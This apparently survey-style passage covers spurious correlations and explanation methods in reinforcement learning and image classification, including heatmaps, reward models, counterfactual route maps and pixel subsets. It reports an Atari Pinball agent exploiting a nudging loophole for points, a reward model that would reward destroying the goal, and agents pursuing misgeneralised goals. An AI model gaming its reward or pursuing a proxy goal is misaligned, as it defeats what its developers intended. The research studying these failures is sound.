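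The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, not the character, the enemies or the ground. It still reached a reward of 5,000, so the scoreboard was enough to succeed in training, but an agent that sees the whole screen might still ignore it. To test that, they blacked out the scoreboard during training. The average reward on new levels rose by about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are probably not due to chance.

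Even with the scoreboard blacked out, the test reward stayed far below 5,000. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the test divided the new levels into separate starting positions, but most of the gap probably had other causes, such as the clouds and the unfamiliar layouts.

An explanation that the agent jumped because the timer showed 12 would be faithful but, like the explanation about menu style, would give no reason why jumping was a good idea.

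### Separating the game from its picture

Song and colleagues call this failure observational overfitting, which means that an agent relies on features of the picture that have no bearing on the underlying game. They describe the game by its state *s*, such as the positions of the character and the enemies, and treat the screen as a drawing of that state:

```
screen = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )
```

The function *f* draws what matters and is the same in every level. The function *g_θ* draws everything else, such as the background, and depends on the level *θ*. The function *h* combines the two into one picture. If levels differ only in *g_θ*, a policy that ignores it earns the same reward in all of them.

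Suppose the state is a single number *s* and the right action is 2*s*. The agent sees two numbers, *s* and *c* × *s*, where *c* depends on the level. It multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. In a training level with *c* = 1, any weights that add up to 2 give perfect play. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights equally, so both end at 1. In a new level with *c* = −1, the agent's output is *s* − *s* = 0, which is wrong unless *s* is zero. Training on both levels would leave only one solution, with weights of 2 and 0, so variety among the training levels can stop the agent from relying on the cue.

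Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent has this problem in a simple one-step control task. In simulations of a longer task, the agent received 100 relevant numbers and, by default, 1,000 irrelevant ones. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant numbers. Adding or widening the policy's layers reduced the gap, even though the larger policies could not represent any additional rules.

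### Heatmaps for agents and the hint pixels

The Sonic heatmaps came from a method that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It works by perturbation:

1. The software blurs a small area around one point of the current frame and leaves earlier frames unchanged.
2. It runs the agent on the blurred frame and records the network's raw score for each action.
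3. It subtracts these scores from the original ones, squares the differences, adds them up and halves the total.
4. It repeats this for points five pixels apart and displays the results as colours.

If the original scores are 2 for "left" and 1 for "right", and blurring the ball changes them to 1 and 2, the ball's importance is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. A blur makes an object's position less certain without adding the sharp edges that a grey square would. The same procedure can explain the agent's estimate of its future reward.

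To test the method, Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games. The pixels showed the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to choose. One group of agents learned to predict the expert's choices from these frames, while a control group learned from frames with random hint pixels. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The heatmaps differed clearly because only the agents with informative hints depended on the hint pixels.

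Both groups saw hint pixels, so the difference cannot be explained by visual prominence, which drew heatmaps to the watermark in the test by Clark and colleagues. However, the researchers compared the maps by eye, and a cue fixed at the edge of the screen is easy to see on a map.

They also showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students. In Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Without heatmaps, 48% of the students thought the agent with the informative hints had the more robust strategy, and 35% chose the control agent. After they watched the same videos with heatmaps, 26% chose the agent with the hints and 58% chose the control agent. Most students also identified the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information. The students did better than the participants in the trial by Adebayo and colleagues, perhaps because they could compare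 a faulty agent with a sound one.

### A reward model that used the score display

When developers cannot write down a rule for the reward, they can train another network, a reward model, to predict it. This network can learn spurious correlations too. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models on the true rewards from games played by expert agents. This should be easier than learning from human judgements, which can be noisy or biased.

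In one test, an agent had to reach a goal block on a small grid. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. Heatmaps suggested that the reward model used only the picture after each move, so the researchers guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if it wasn't. They tested this with handmade pictures. When they added many goals, the output was negative. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1 even though the agent hadn't reached it, so the model would reward an agent for destroying the goal.

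In the submarine game Seaquest, the heatmaps consistently marked the score display, while in Breakout they marked the ball. Both games show a score, but Seaquest updates it at the same time as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help the model. The Seaquest model could detect a reward from the changed pixels without being able to read the digits. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

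The noisier model was still good enough to train an agent that played better than chance. The table gives the true Seaquest scores of agents after training:

| Reward used in training | Score displayed | Score removed |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1,746 | 934 |
| Reward model | 712 | 540 |

Agents trained on the true reward also did much worse without the display, so the fall from 712 to 540 may have little to do with the reward model. Michaud and colleagues conclude that researchers can use heatmaps to predict when a reward model's output will change, but not whether the change will alter what an agent learns. For example, multiplying every reward by ten changes every output but not the best policy.

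### The Pinball loophole

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to study an agent that played Atari Pinball better than humans. The heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, which players normally use to hit the ball. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agent move the ball close to a switch without using the flippers. It then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would end the turn after a few strong nudges, but the Atari version did not.

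The researchers group this with the copyright tag as a Clever Hans strategy, but the cause is different. Hitting the switch earns points, so the switch is not a spurious cue. The agent found a loophole in the game, and the heatmap highlighted features that mattered for the score. The developers would have to change the game or the reward to fix this, because hiding part of the screen would not work.

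### Heatmaps as hypotheses

In the Pinball case, people could watch the agent play to confirm what the heatmaps suggested. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) report in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that such checks are rare. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used heatmaps as evidence. Only three had further experimental support, and for one of those the support was more heatmaps.

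The critics give several reasons why a heatmap cannot establish such a claim by itself. Blurring pixels creates images that could never appear in the game, and the network may respond to them unpredictably. The same pixels can represent several things. A bright area over a gap in the Breakout wall might mean that the agent is aiming for the gap, or that it is responding to the remaining bricks. People then choose the explanation they expect. Some explanations are impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

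Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating which objects are important, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should result. Researchers can then test this by changing the state of the game and letting the game redraw the screen. Atrey and colleagues did so for the popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. When they mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, the heatmap no longer marked it in the same way. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. So the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels, although it might still have learned to aim at one in a familiar place.

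Another test keeps only what the heatmap marks, replaces the rest with background and checks whether the agent still chooses the same action. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, applied it to the blur method. The agent kept its original action in 16.9% of cases in *Super Mario Bros.* and 92.7% in a driving simulation. They argue that blurring one area at a time misses the joint effect of several areas. Their alternative, VisionMask, a separate network that learns which pixels to keep, scored 95.9% and 98.1% respectively. But VisionMask is trained to preserve the agent's action, which is what this test measures. A high score also doesn't show that people will interpret the map correctly.

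### Errors of recognition and errors of decision

When an agent fails outside its training conditions, the cause may be that its network never extracted the relevant information, or that it extracted the information and made poor use of it. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how to tell these apart. They divide the agent into a recognition part, which turns the image into a short list of numbers, and a decision part, which turns the numbers into an action. Then they compare three rewards in the test environment:

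- *A* is the reward of an agent trained there from the start.
- *B* is the reward when the original recognition part stays fixed and only the decision part is retrained there.
- *C* is the reward of the original agent.

```
total loss  =  A − C  =  (A − B)  +  (B − C)
                        recognition   decision
```

If retraining the decision part restores the reward, the recognition part must have supplied the necessary information all along.

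The researchers built mazes in which an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. In training, the colour of the key and door revealed the door's position: red for north, green for centre and blue for south. In the test, both were always grey. The researchers also added a progress bar to a deterministic version of Pong, a simple table tennis game, to count the frames since the start. In the test, they changed the starting state but not the count. They hid parts of the image to control what each agent could learn. All the agents did almost perfectly in training. In the table, 0 means no loss and 1 means the maximum loss.

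| What the agent saw | Total loss in the test | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, full image | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Maze, true door hidden among false ones | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Maze, colours hidden | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pong, full image | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Pong, frame counter only | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Pong, everything except the counter | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Pong agent that saw the full image failed because of the counter, since an agent trained without the counter lost no performance. Almost all of the full-image agent's loss was in the decision part. Its recognition part still passed on enough information to play well, so retraining the last layers repaired it. Deep feature reweighting, one of the methods that Delzer and Bender tested on photographs, also relies on the earlier layers still passing on enough information. For the agent that saw only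 the counter, most of the loss was in recognition, and retraining the decision part could not recover it.

Hüyük and colleagues also tried to stop the maze agent from using colour by shortening its list of numbers. The decision loss fell but the recognition loss rose, because the agent kept the colour and discarded other information, and the total did not improve. The method has a practical limit because it requires training new agents in the test environment, and by then a developer already knows what has changed. It also doesn't identify the cue.

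### Showing the agent only the objects

A developer who knows about a timer can black it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general remedy called OCCAM, which uses software to put a box around each object in the game and blank out the rest of the screen. The simplest version keeps the objects' appearance. Others replace each object with a white rectangle, give each kind of object its own shade, or put each kind in a separate image, called a plane.

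The researchers tested OCCAM on a known fault in Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can position its paddle by watching the opponent and largely ignoring the ball. The researchers trained agents on normal Pong, then made the opponent stand still whenever the ball moved towards the agent, which should make the game easier. Scores range from −21 (a complete defeat) to 21 (a perfect win).

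| Input to the agent | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screen | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects with their appearance | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| White rectangles | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| One shade per kind of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| One plane per kind of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

Agents given a list of object properties, such as position, did worst, so named features did not stop them from using the cue. The masks did not remove the cue either, because the opponent's paddle was visible in training. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masking, combined with a network design that favours nearby things, leads the agent to use the ball, which touches its paddle. This cannot be the whole reason, because the agents that saw the whole screen had the same kind of network.

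Across several games, masked agents also coped better with visual changes such as recoloured objects. White rectangles and planes worked well because they contain no colours from the original screen. The masks helped much less when the rules of a game changed, for example how the cars move in Freeway.

Masking can also remove a causally relevant feature. In Riverraid, the player flies along a river, and the masks hide its banks. Masked agents scored about 8,000 on the original river, slightly more than the agent that saw the whole screen, apparently because they had learned the river's course through play. When the researchers changed the river's layout, the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,700 and 2,950, while the score of the agent that saw the whole screen fell only from 7,849 to 6,689. The masked agents relied on a fixed sequence, much like an agent that follows a timer. Whether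 a mask would hide a timer depends on whether the software counts it as an object.

### Tracking reliance during training

A heatmap of a finished agent does not show when it began to rely on a cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a Breakout agent through training and found that relevance was concentrated first on the ball, then also on the paddle, and finally on the corners where the agent dug tunnels. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) made this analysis systematic in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the relevance of the pixels in each object and track each object's share as training proceeds. Because they use the same frames throughout, any change in the shares must come from the network.

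In their own version of Pong, the largest share of the emphasis was at first on the displayed scores. It then moved to the ball, the opponent's paddle and finally the agent's own paddle, at about the time the agent began to play well. The early emphasis on the scores may only reflect an untrained network's strong response to bright digits, so it isn't evidence enough that the agent had learned to use them.

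Beylier and colleagues checked their findings in Breakout by changing the game's colours. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. The DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When the bricks changed colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their reward at some points in training, while the others were hardly affected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of about 400 in the normal game, so this weakness did not show in the ordinary results.

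### Colour or shape

Two cues may also both predict an agent's reward perfectly. If the goal in every training maze is a yellow line, the agent gets the same reward whether it looks for yellow things or for lines. Whether either feature is spurious depends on the intended goal. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent competently pursues something other than that goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for it in a game where a mouse needs keys to open chests. The test levels have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys probably treats keys as a goal in themselves.

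In a 2022 experiment, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line and then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went for the gem, which suggests that they preferred colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. They got the same result with a red line and a yellow gem, but many agents preferred the line when it was green.

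The explanation is that computers store an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking at only the red or only the green channel. An agent that uses the green channel goes to a green line, while one that uses the red channel goes to the yellow gem. The researchers believe the red line did not have the same effect as the green one because the colours of the background textures are spread unevenly across the three channels. On a plain black background, red and green lines attracted roughly equal numbers of agents.

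"The agent prefers yellow" is thus an interpretable explanation that predicts the original result, but it is not faithful. The color channel is not a complete explanation either, since agents' preferences between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line. Chance also affects what an agent prefers. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the selection of training mazes. Only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

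In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. Some agents had one goal, and others were retrained on a second. When the agents then chose between pairs of objects, shape usually mattered more than colour. Retrained agents were often still attracted to their first goal. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, while the new feature gained less.

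Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed target, and features that the network picks up easily receive more of the increase. Suppose the target is 5 and shape receives four times as much as colour. Training on a red cross gives the cross shape a value of 4 and red a value of 1. A red diamond then starts at 1, so training on it adds only 3.2 to the diamond shape and 0.8 to red. Without the first stage, the diamond shape would have received 4. The red cross is now worth 4 + 1.8 = 5.8, more than the red diamond's 5, and the model predicts that the agent will choose the cross about 69% of the time.

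When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that a different seed can reverse an agent's preference. The model may therefore describe the typical result of a training sequence better than it predicts what a particular agent will do.

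## Route planning from map images, and pixel patterns people cannot name

The maze agents that seemed to prefer yellow were using a colour channel, an unfamiliar cue that a person can still name and test for. A network can also respond to faint patterns, spread over thousands of pixels, that have no name. These patterns are a particular problem for counterfactual explanations, because the smallest change that alters a decision may be invisible to people.

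### A route planner that reads maps

Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *CF-OPT*, explain the decisions of a system that plans routes on maps from the video game *Warcraft*. Each map is a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels that shows forest, rock, water and other terrain. The system works in two stages. A neural network first predicts from the image how much it costs to cross each area. An optimisation program then finds the cheapest route from the top left corner to the bottom right:

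```
y*(x) = the route y with the lowest total cost φ(x)ᵀy
```

Here *x* is the image and *φ*(*x*) is the list of predicted costs. A route *y* is a list with a 1 for each area it crosses and a 0 for every other area, so *φ*(*x*)ᵀ*y* is the route's total predicted cost. The training set contains 10,000 maps with their true costs and cheapest routes.

### Three types of explanation

A user of this planner might want to know why it didn't take the route that an expert would have chosen. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, defined two types of counterfactual answer for such questions, and CF-OPT adds a third:

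- A relative explanation is a changed map on which the expert's route costs no more than the planner's original route.
- An absolute explanation is a changed map on which the expert's route is the cheapest of all.
- An ε-explanation needs no expert. It is a changed map on which the original route costs at least 1 + ε times as much as the cheapest one.

Suppose that on a changed map the original route costs 24, the expert's route costs 22 and a third route costs 20. This map is a relative explanation, because 22 is less than 24. It is not an absolute explanation, because the third route costs less than the expert's. It is an ε-explanation for ε = 0.2, because 24 is 1.2 times 20.

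CF-OPT expresses each condition as a number *h*(*x*), which must be zero or less:

```
relative:        h(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(y_expert − y_original)
absolute:        h(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(y_expert − y*(x))
ε-explanation:   h(x) = φ(x)ᵀ((1 + ε) · y*(x) − y_original)
```

In the example, *h* is −2 for the relative explanation, 2 for the absolute one and 0 for the ε-explanation.

Forel and colleagues had applied the first two types to features in a table. In one case, a delivery route through Los Angeles would have been the best choice if it had been morning instead of midday. That explanation is easy to understand because the feature that changes has a name, but a change to an image doesn't come with one.

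### Why the nearest map looks unchanged

Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues looked for an explanation by adjusting the pixels directly to find the nearest image that met the condition. The resulting map looked the same as the original but produced a different route. They had to magnify the difference between the two images tenfold to make it visible.

Researchers call such an edit an adversarial perturbation. It changes the decision through features that people do not recognise as concepts, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026).

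A simplified calculation shows why the nearest change tends to be invisible. The map consists of 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert's route has a total cost 1 higher than the planner's, and that changing any one of these numbers by 1 in the right direction would reduce the difference by 0.01. Changing every number in its right direction by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, would then reduce the difference by 27,648 × 0.01 / 255 = 1.08, which is enough to change the route.

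Repainting a patch of 100 pixels could have the same effect, but each of the patch's 300 numbers would have to change by 0.36, which is easy to see. The repainted map is almost ten times as far from the original by the usual measure of distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A search for the nearest map will therefore find the invisible change.

The resulting explanation is faithful, since the planner would have chosen the other route. A reader could understand the counterfactual about menu style, but nobody can learn anything from 27,648 tiny adjustments.

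### Searching among realistic maps

CF-OPT avoids this problem by searching only among images that look like maps. It uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a map into a code of 64 numbers, and the decoder draws a map from such a code. The set of possible codes is called the latent space. The search works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the original map into a code *z*.
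2. The decoder draws a map *d*(*z*), and the planner predicts its costs and finds the cheapest route.
3. The program checks whether the map meets the condition for an explanation and saves it if it is clearly better than the best one so far.
4. The program adjusts the code to bring the map closer to meeting the condition while keeping it similar to the original. The weight on the condition grows for as long as the map fails to meet it.
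5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to 3,000 times, and the program returns the best map.

The cheapest route changes in jumps, so it gives the program no gradient to follow. In step 4, the program therefore treats the current route as fixed and follows the predicted costs, which change smoothly. The problem it solves is:

```
minimise     ‖x₀ − d(z)‖² + β(‖z‖ − 7.97)²
subject to   h(d(z)) = 0
```

The first term keeps the new map close to the original map *x*₀. The second term is needed because a decoder can produce unrealistic images from unusual codes. Training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, in which each of a code's 64 numbers has an average square of 1. The squares add up to about 64, so most codes have a length near 8, or 7.97 on average. The length was within 2 of this value for 99.8% of the training maps.

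Passing a map through the autoencoder can also alter the predicted costs, and so change the route before the search begins. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues therefore penalise the autoencoder during training for altering the costs. With this penalty, the original routes were more stable, and at moderate penalty strengths the redrawn images were also more accurate.

The maps that CF-OPT finds are easy to read. In one example, the planner's route goes around a mountain and the alternative crosses it diagonally. The new map extends the mountain to the bottom edge and leaves everything else unchanged, so the detour is no longer worthwhile. In another, a forest disappears from the left edge. A series of ε-explanations shows that small changes to the forest in the middle of one map would make the original route's travel cost 30%, 50% or up to 70% higher than that of the best route. A user could take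 this as a reason to check that part of the map carefully.

To measure plausibility, the researchers passed the new maps through an autoencoder again and checked whether the planner's chosen route was still a good one. Adversarial perturbations tend to vanish when this is done, because the code is too small to store them. On 40 maps from each kind of search, this test separated adversarial maps from plausible ones better than a test based on the images alone. However, the search and the test both used autoencoders trained on the same maps, which may favour CF-OPT. The researchers did not test whether seeing the maps helped people understand the planner.

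### What a realistic map may leave out

CF-OPT can show only changes that its decoder can draw. The direct search showed that the planner responds to invisible patterns, but a user who saw only the extended mountain would not know this. They might conclude that the planner reacts only to terrain, and then trust it on maps from another source whose pixels differ in ways nobody can see.

The generators that Kumar and colleagues trained on X-rays revealed a spurious cue, but it was a conspicuous black dot in thousands of training images. Compressing an image of 27,648 numbers into a code of 64 numbers will probably lose faint patterns first.

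Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this argument in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They first trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits, then used three methods to change an image of a 9 so that the network would classify it as a 7. A direct search gave an image almost identical to the original, a second method gave something like an adversarial perturbation, and a search with an autoencoder gave a fairly convincing 7. The network was highly confident that each image was a 7, so we cannot use its confidence to tell which image best explained the network.

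The researchers therefore generated images from the classifier itself. They started with noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the classifier's score for the target class, adding a little more noise at each step. They call a counterfactual unfaithful if it is far from these images, and implausible if it is far from real images of the class. Their method, ECCCo, steers the search towards inputs that the classifier scores highly and with little uncertainty, without using an autoencoder. The table gives the unfaithfulness scores (lower is better), which are on different scales for digits and house prices.

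| Data and model | Direct search | Search with autoencoder | ECCCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| House prices, ordinary networks | 4.04 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| House prices, networks also trained to model the data | 1.71 | 1.39 | 1.40 |

The autoencoder gave the most plausible results of the three methods in every row, and it was never clearly less faithful than the direct search. It was much more faithful than the direct search for the networks in the last row, which had learned what realistic data look like. This counts against a general conflict between plausibility and faithfulness. But ECCCo was more faithful than the autoencoder for the two weaker models, in the first and third rows, although the difference on digits was tiny.

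A more direct hint comes from a variant of ECCCo that searches only along the main directions in which the data vary. On the simple digit network, this restriction raised unfaithfulness from 0.243 to 0.246. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that vulnerable models may be sensitive to the variation it leaves out. If so, restricting the search to realistic changes hides the most in vulnerable models, which are the ones that most need checking. The evidence is thin, and a better test would be to plant a faint pixel pattern on easily crossed terrain in the planner's training maps, as Adebayo and colleagues planted a blur in X-rays, and see whether CF-OPT reveals it.

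A realistic counterfactual may also fail to show anything important about the model. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's output can vary erratically even among realistic images, so the nearest realistic change may exploit a local quirk. They argue that a poor-quality image that reveals the features a model uses is more useful than a good one that doesn't. Their method trains a smoother copy of the classifier, searches for counterfactuals with the copy, and checks against the original whether the decision has changed. It also blocks changes it has already found, so that a second counterfactual has to reveal a different feature. Smoothing has a similar drawback to the autoencoder, because it can steer the search away from quirks that do affect the original model's decisions.

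### Irrelevant features in stock ordering

An experiment by Forel and colleagues shows that the type of explanation can also determine whether a user learns about irrelevant features. In the experiment, a retailer had to order 20 products before knowing the demand. Two features influenced demand, one for each half of the products, and the researchers added two random features unrelated to it. A random forest of 100 decision trees selected past observations that resembled the current situation, and an optimisation program calculated the best order from them.

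The researchers then took the best order for another randomly chosen situation and asked when it would be better than the current order (a relative explanation) and when it would be the best order possible (an absolute explanation). Relative explanations mostly changed the two relevant features, while absolute explanations changed the two relevant and two irrelevant features about equally. This was true for every training set, from 50 to 800 observations.

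The likely reason is that an absolute explanation has to meet a stricter condition. Shifting demand in roughly the right direction is enough to make one order better than another, but to make a particular order the best, the search has to reproduce almost exactly the weights that the forest gave to past observations. A forest trained on limited data sometimes splits on irrelevant features by chance, so these features also affect the weights.

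The relative explanations are easier to use and closer to what drives demand. But if the forest's orders depend slightly on irrelevant features, only the absolute explanations show it.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough

Carter, Jain and colleagues report in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that networks rely on patterns people cannot name, even in unaltered images. They use "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. If so, realistic counterfactuals that hide such patterns cannot be defended on the grounds that adversarial perturbations do not occur in ordinary images.

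They used a method from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, which looks for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that is enough for a confident decision when all the others are masked:

1. The program tries masking each remaining pixel in turn and permanently masks the one whose loss reduces the model's confidence least.
2. It repeats this until every pixel is masked.
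3. It restores the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

The resulting set of pixels *S* satisfies *f*(*x_S*) ≥ *τ*, where *f*(*x_S*) is the model's confidence when given only those pixels and *τ* is the threshold. Removing any one pixel from *S* would lower the confidence below *τ*. An image of 32 by 32 pixels needs about half a million evaluations. For larger images, the researchers used gradients to choose many pixels at a time.

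On CIFAR-10, a collection of such small photographs in ten classes, networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels to be 99% confident. The researchers then kept the 5% of pixels that lasted longest in step 1 and measured the accuracy of a ResNet18:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
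| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people who saw only the selected pixels got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the full photographs. The four people's accuracy rose with the number of pixels shown.

For ImageNet photographs, the network Inception v3 needed 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were along the edges of the picture. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mainly on the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

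As in other tests that blank out parts of an image, the masking itself could cause the network's confidence. But a new network trained on the selected pixels alone did just as well on new images (fourth row of the table). Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real statistical signals.

This conclusion may be too strong. The program chose the pixels with the help of a network that had seen the whole photograph, so their arrangement can reveal that network's answer, and the new network could have learned to use that clue. The last row avoids this problem because its pixels were chosen at random. Scattered pixels do contain a signal, but only enough for 51% accuracy.

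The selected pixels were also specific to one network. A second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, recognised only 25.8% of the first one's subsets. This casts doubt on a test in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which counts a counterfactual as non-adversarial if it also changes the decision of a retrained model. If the original and retrained models rely on different patterns, the test could reject a counterfactual that correctly shows what the original uses.

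Carter and colleagues warn that explanation methods designed to agree with human expectations can mislead users into thinking that a model works as intended. They also found that averaging the outputs of several networks and deleting a random 20% of the pixels from every image each partly remedied overinterpretation, increasing the number of pixels a network needed. Deleting pixels lowered a ResNet18's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images. Training a network to resist adversarial perturbations did not prevent overinterpretation.

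### Pixel sets in newer models

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs. Their program masks combinations of large areas in a photograph, divides the areas that affect the model's answer into smaller ones, and ranks the pixels by influence. It then reveals pixels, starting with the most influential, until the model returns to its original answer at any level of confidence.

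The share of the image that a model needed ranged from about 5% for the largest models of two recent designs, ConvNext and EVA, to 25% for the older Inception-ResNet. The models also used different pixels. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of both sets, so identical sets score 1. For the best models of each design, the coefficient was between 0.14 and 0.30. It was low partly because the sets differ in size. Even if all of EVA's pixels lay within Inception-ResNet's much larger set, the coefficient would be only about 0.4.

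Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small sets may be a sign of overfitting and raise safety concerns. But the models with the smallest sets were also among the most accurate, at about 89% compared with 81% for Inception-ResNet. A model that recognises a peacock from a small part of its body may simply be good at recognising peacocks. Kelly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the pixels their program found nearly always overlapped the object. A small set is therefore evidence of a spurious cue only if its pixels are irrelevant to the right answer.

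The two studies also had opposite results for wrong answers. Carter and colleagues found that networks needed fewer pixels for wrong answers than for right ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that wrong answers needed more, by 2.6% of the image. The studies used different models, photographs and stopping rules, so the size of a pixel set isn't yet a reliable sign of an error.

### Training on counterfactuals

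Researchers can also test whether invisible patterns carry real information by training a network on them. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) edited the training photographs in Waterbirds until a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen target class. They labelled each edited picture with that class, even if it was wrong for the bird, and trained a new network on these pictures. Because the targets were random, the original contents of the pictures no longer predicted the labels, so the new network could learn only from the edits.

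Some of the edits were adversarial perturbations. Others were plausible counterfactuals, which the researchers made by minimising four terms:

```
‖x′ − x‖²  +  γ · error(x′, target)  −  τ · density(x′, target)  +  β · (number of changed values)
```

The first term keeps the edited picture *x*′ close to the original *x*, and the second changes the classifier's decision. The third rewards pictures that resemble real examples of the target class, and the fourth keeps the number of changes small. The table gives the accuracy on unedited test photographs. The worst group is the combination of bird and background for which a network is least accurate.

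| Training pictures | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial edits (three kinds) | 86.0% to 88.6% | 56.6% to 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

The networks trained on adversarial edits, which people can hardly see, got more than half of every group right. The patterns in those edits must therefore carry information that also helps with ordinary photographs, and an explanation that leaves them out may omit part of how a model makes its everyday decisions.

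Plausible counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points over standard training, and the method, unlike Group DRO, needs no group labels. On a second dataset, where large dogs mostly appear outdoors and small dogs indoors, the researchers report an advantage over adversarial edits but not over standard training.

Sadiku and colleagues credit the improvement to plausibility, which they believe directs the network towards the birds. They support this with heatmaps in which the bird stands out more. But their counterfactuals were both more realistic than the adversarial edits and limited to fewer pixels. Training on edits that change few pixels but ignore realism would show which difference led to the improvement.

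## Fur colour in photographs of cats and dogs

To find a counterfactual, an experimenter starts from a decision and looks for a small change that would alter it. An experimenter can also start from a property, such as fur colour, change it and see how the model responds. Unlike a heatmap, this second method can separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as the shape of a dog's head and the colour of its fur.

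In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler studied fur colour as a spurious correlation in photographs of cats and dogs. They used a vision-language model to sort the animals into dark and light, and checked the sorting by hand. They then trained three networks of the same design: one on all the photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs.

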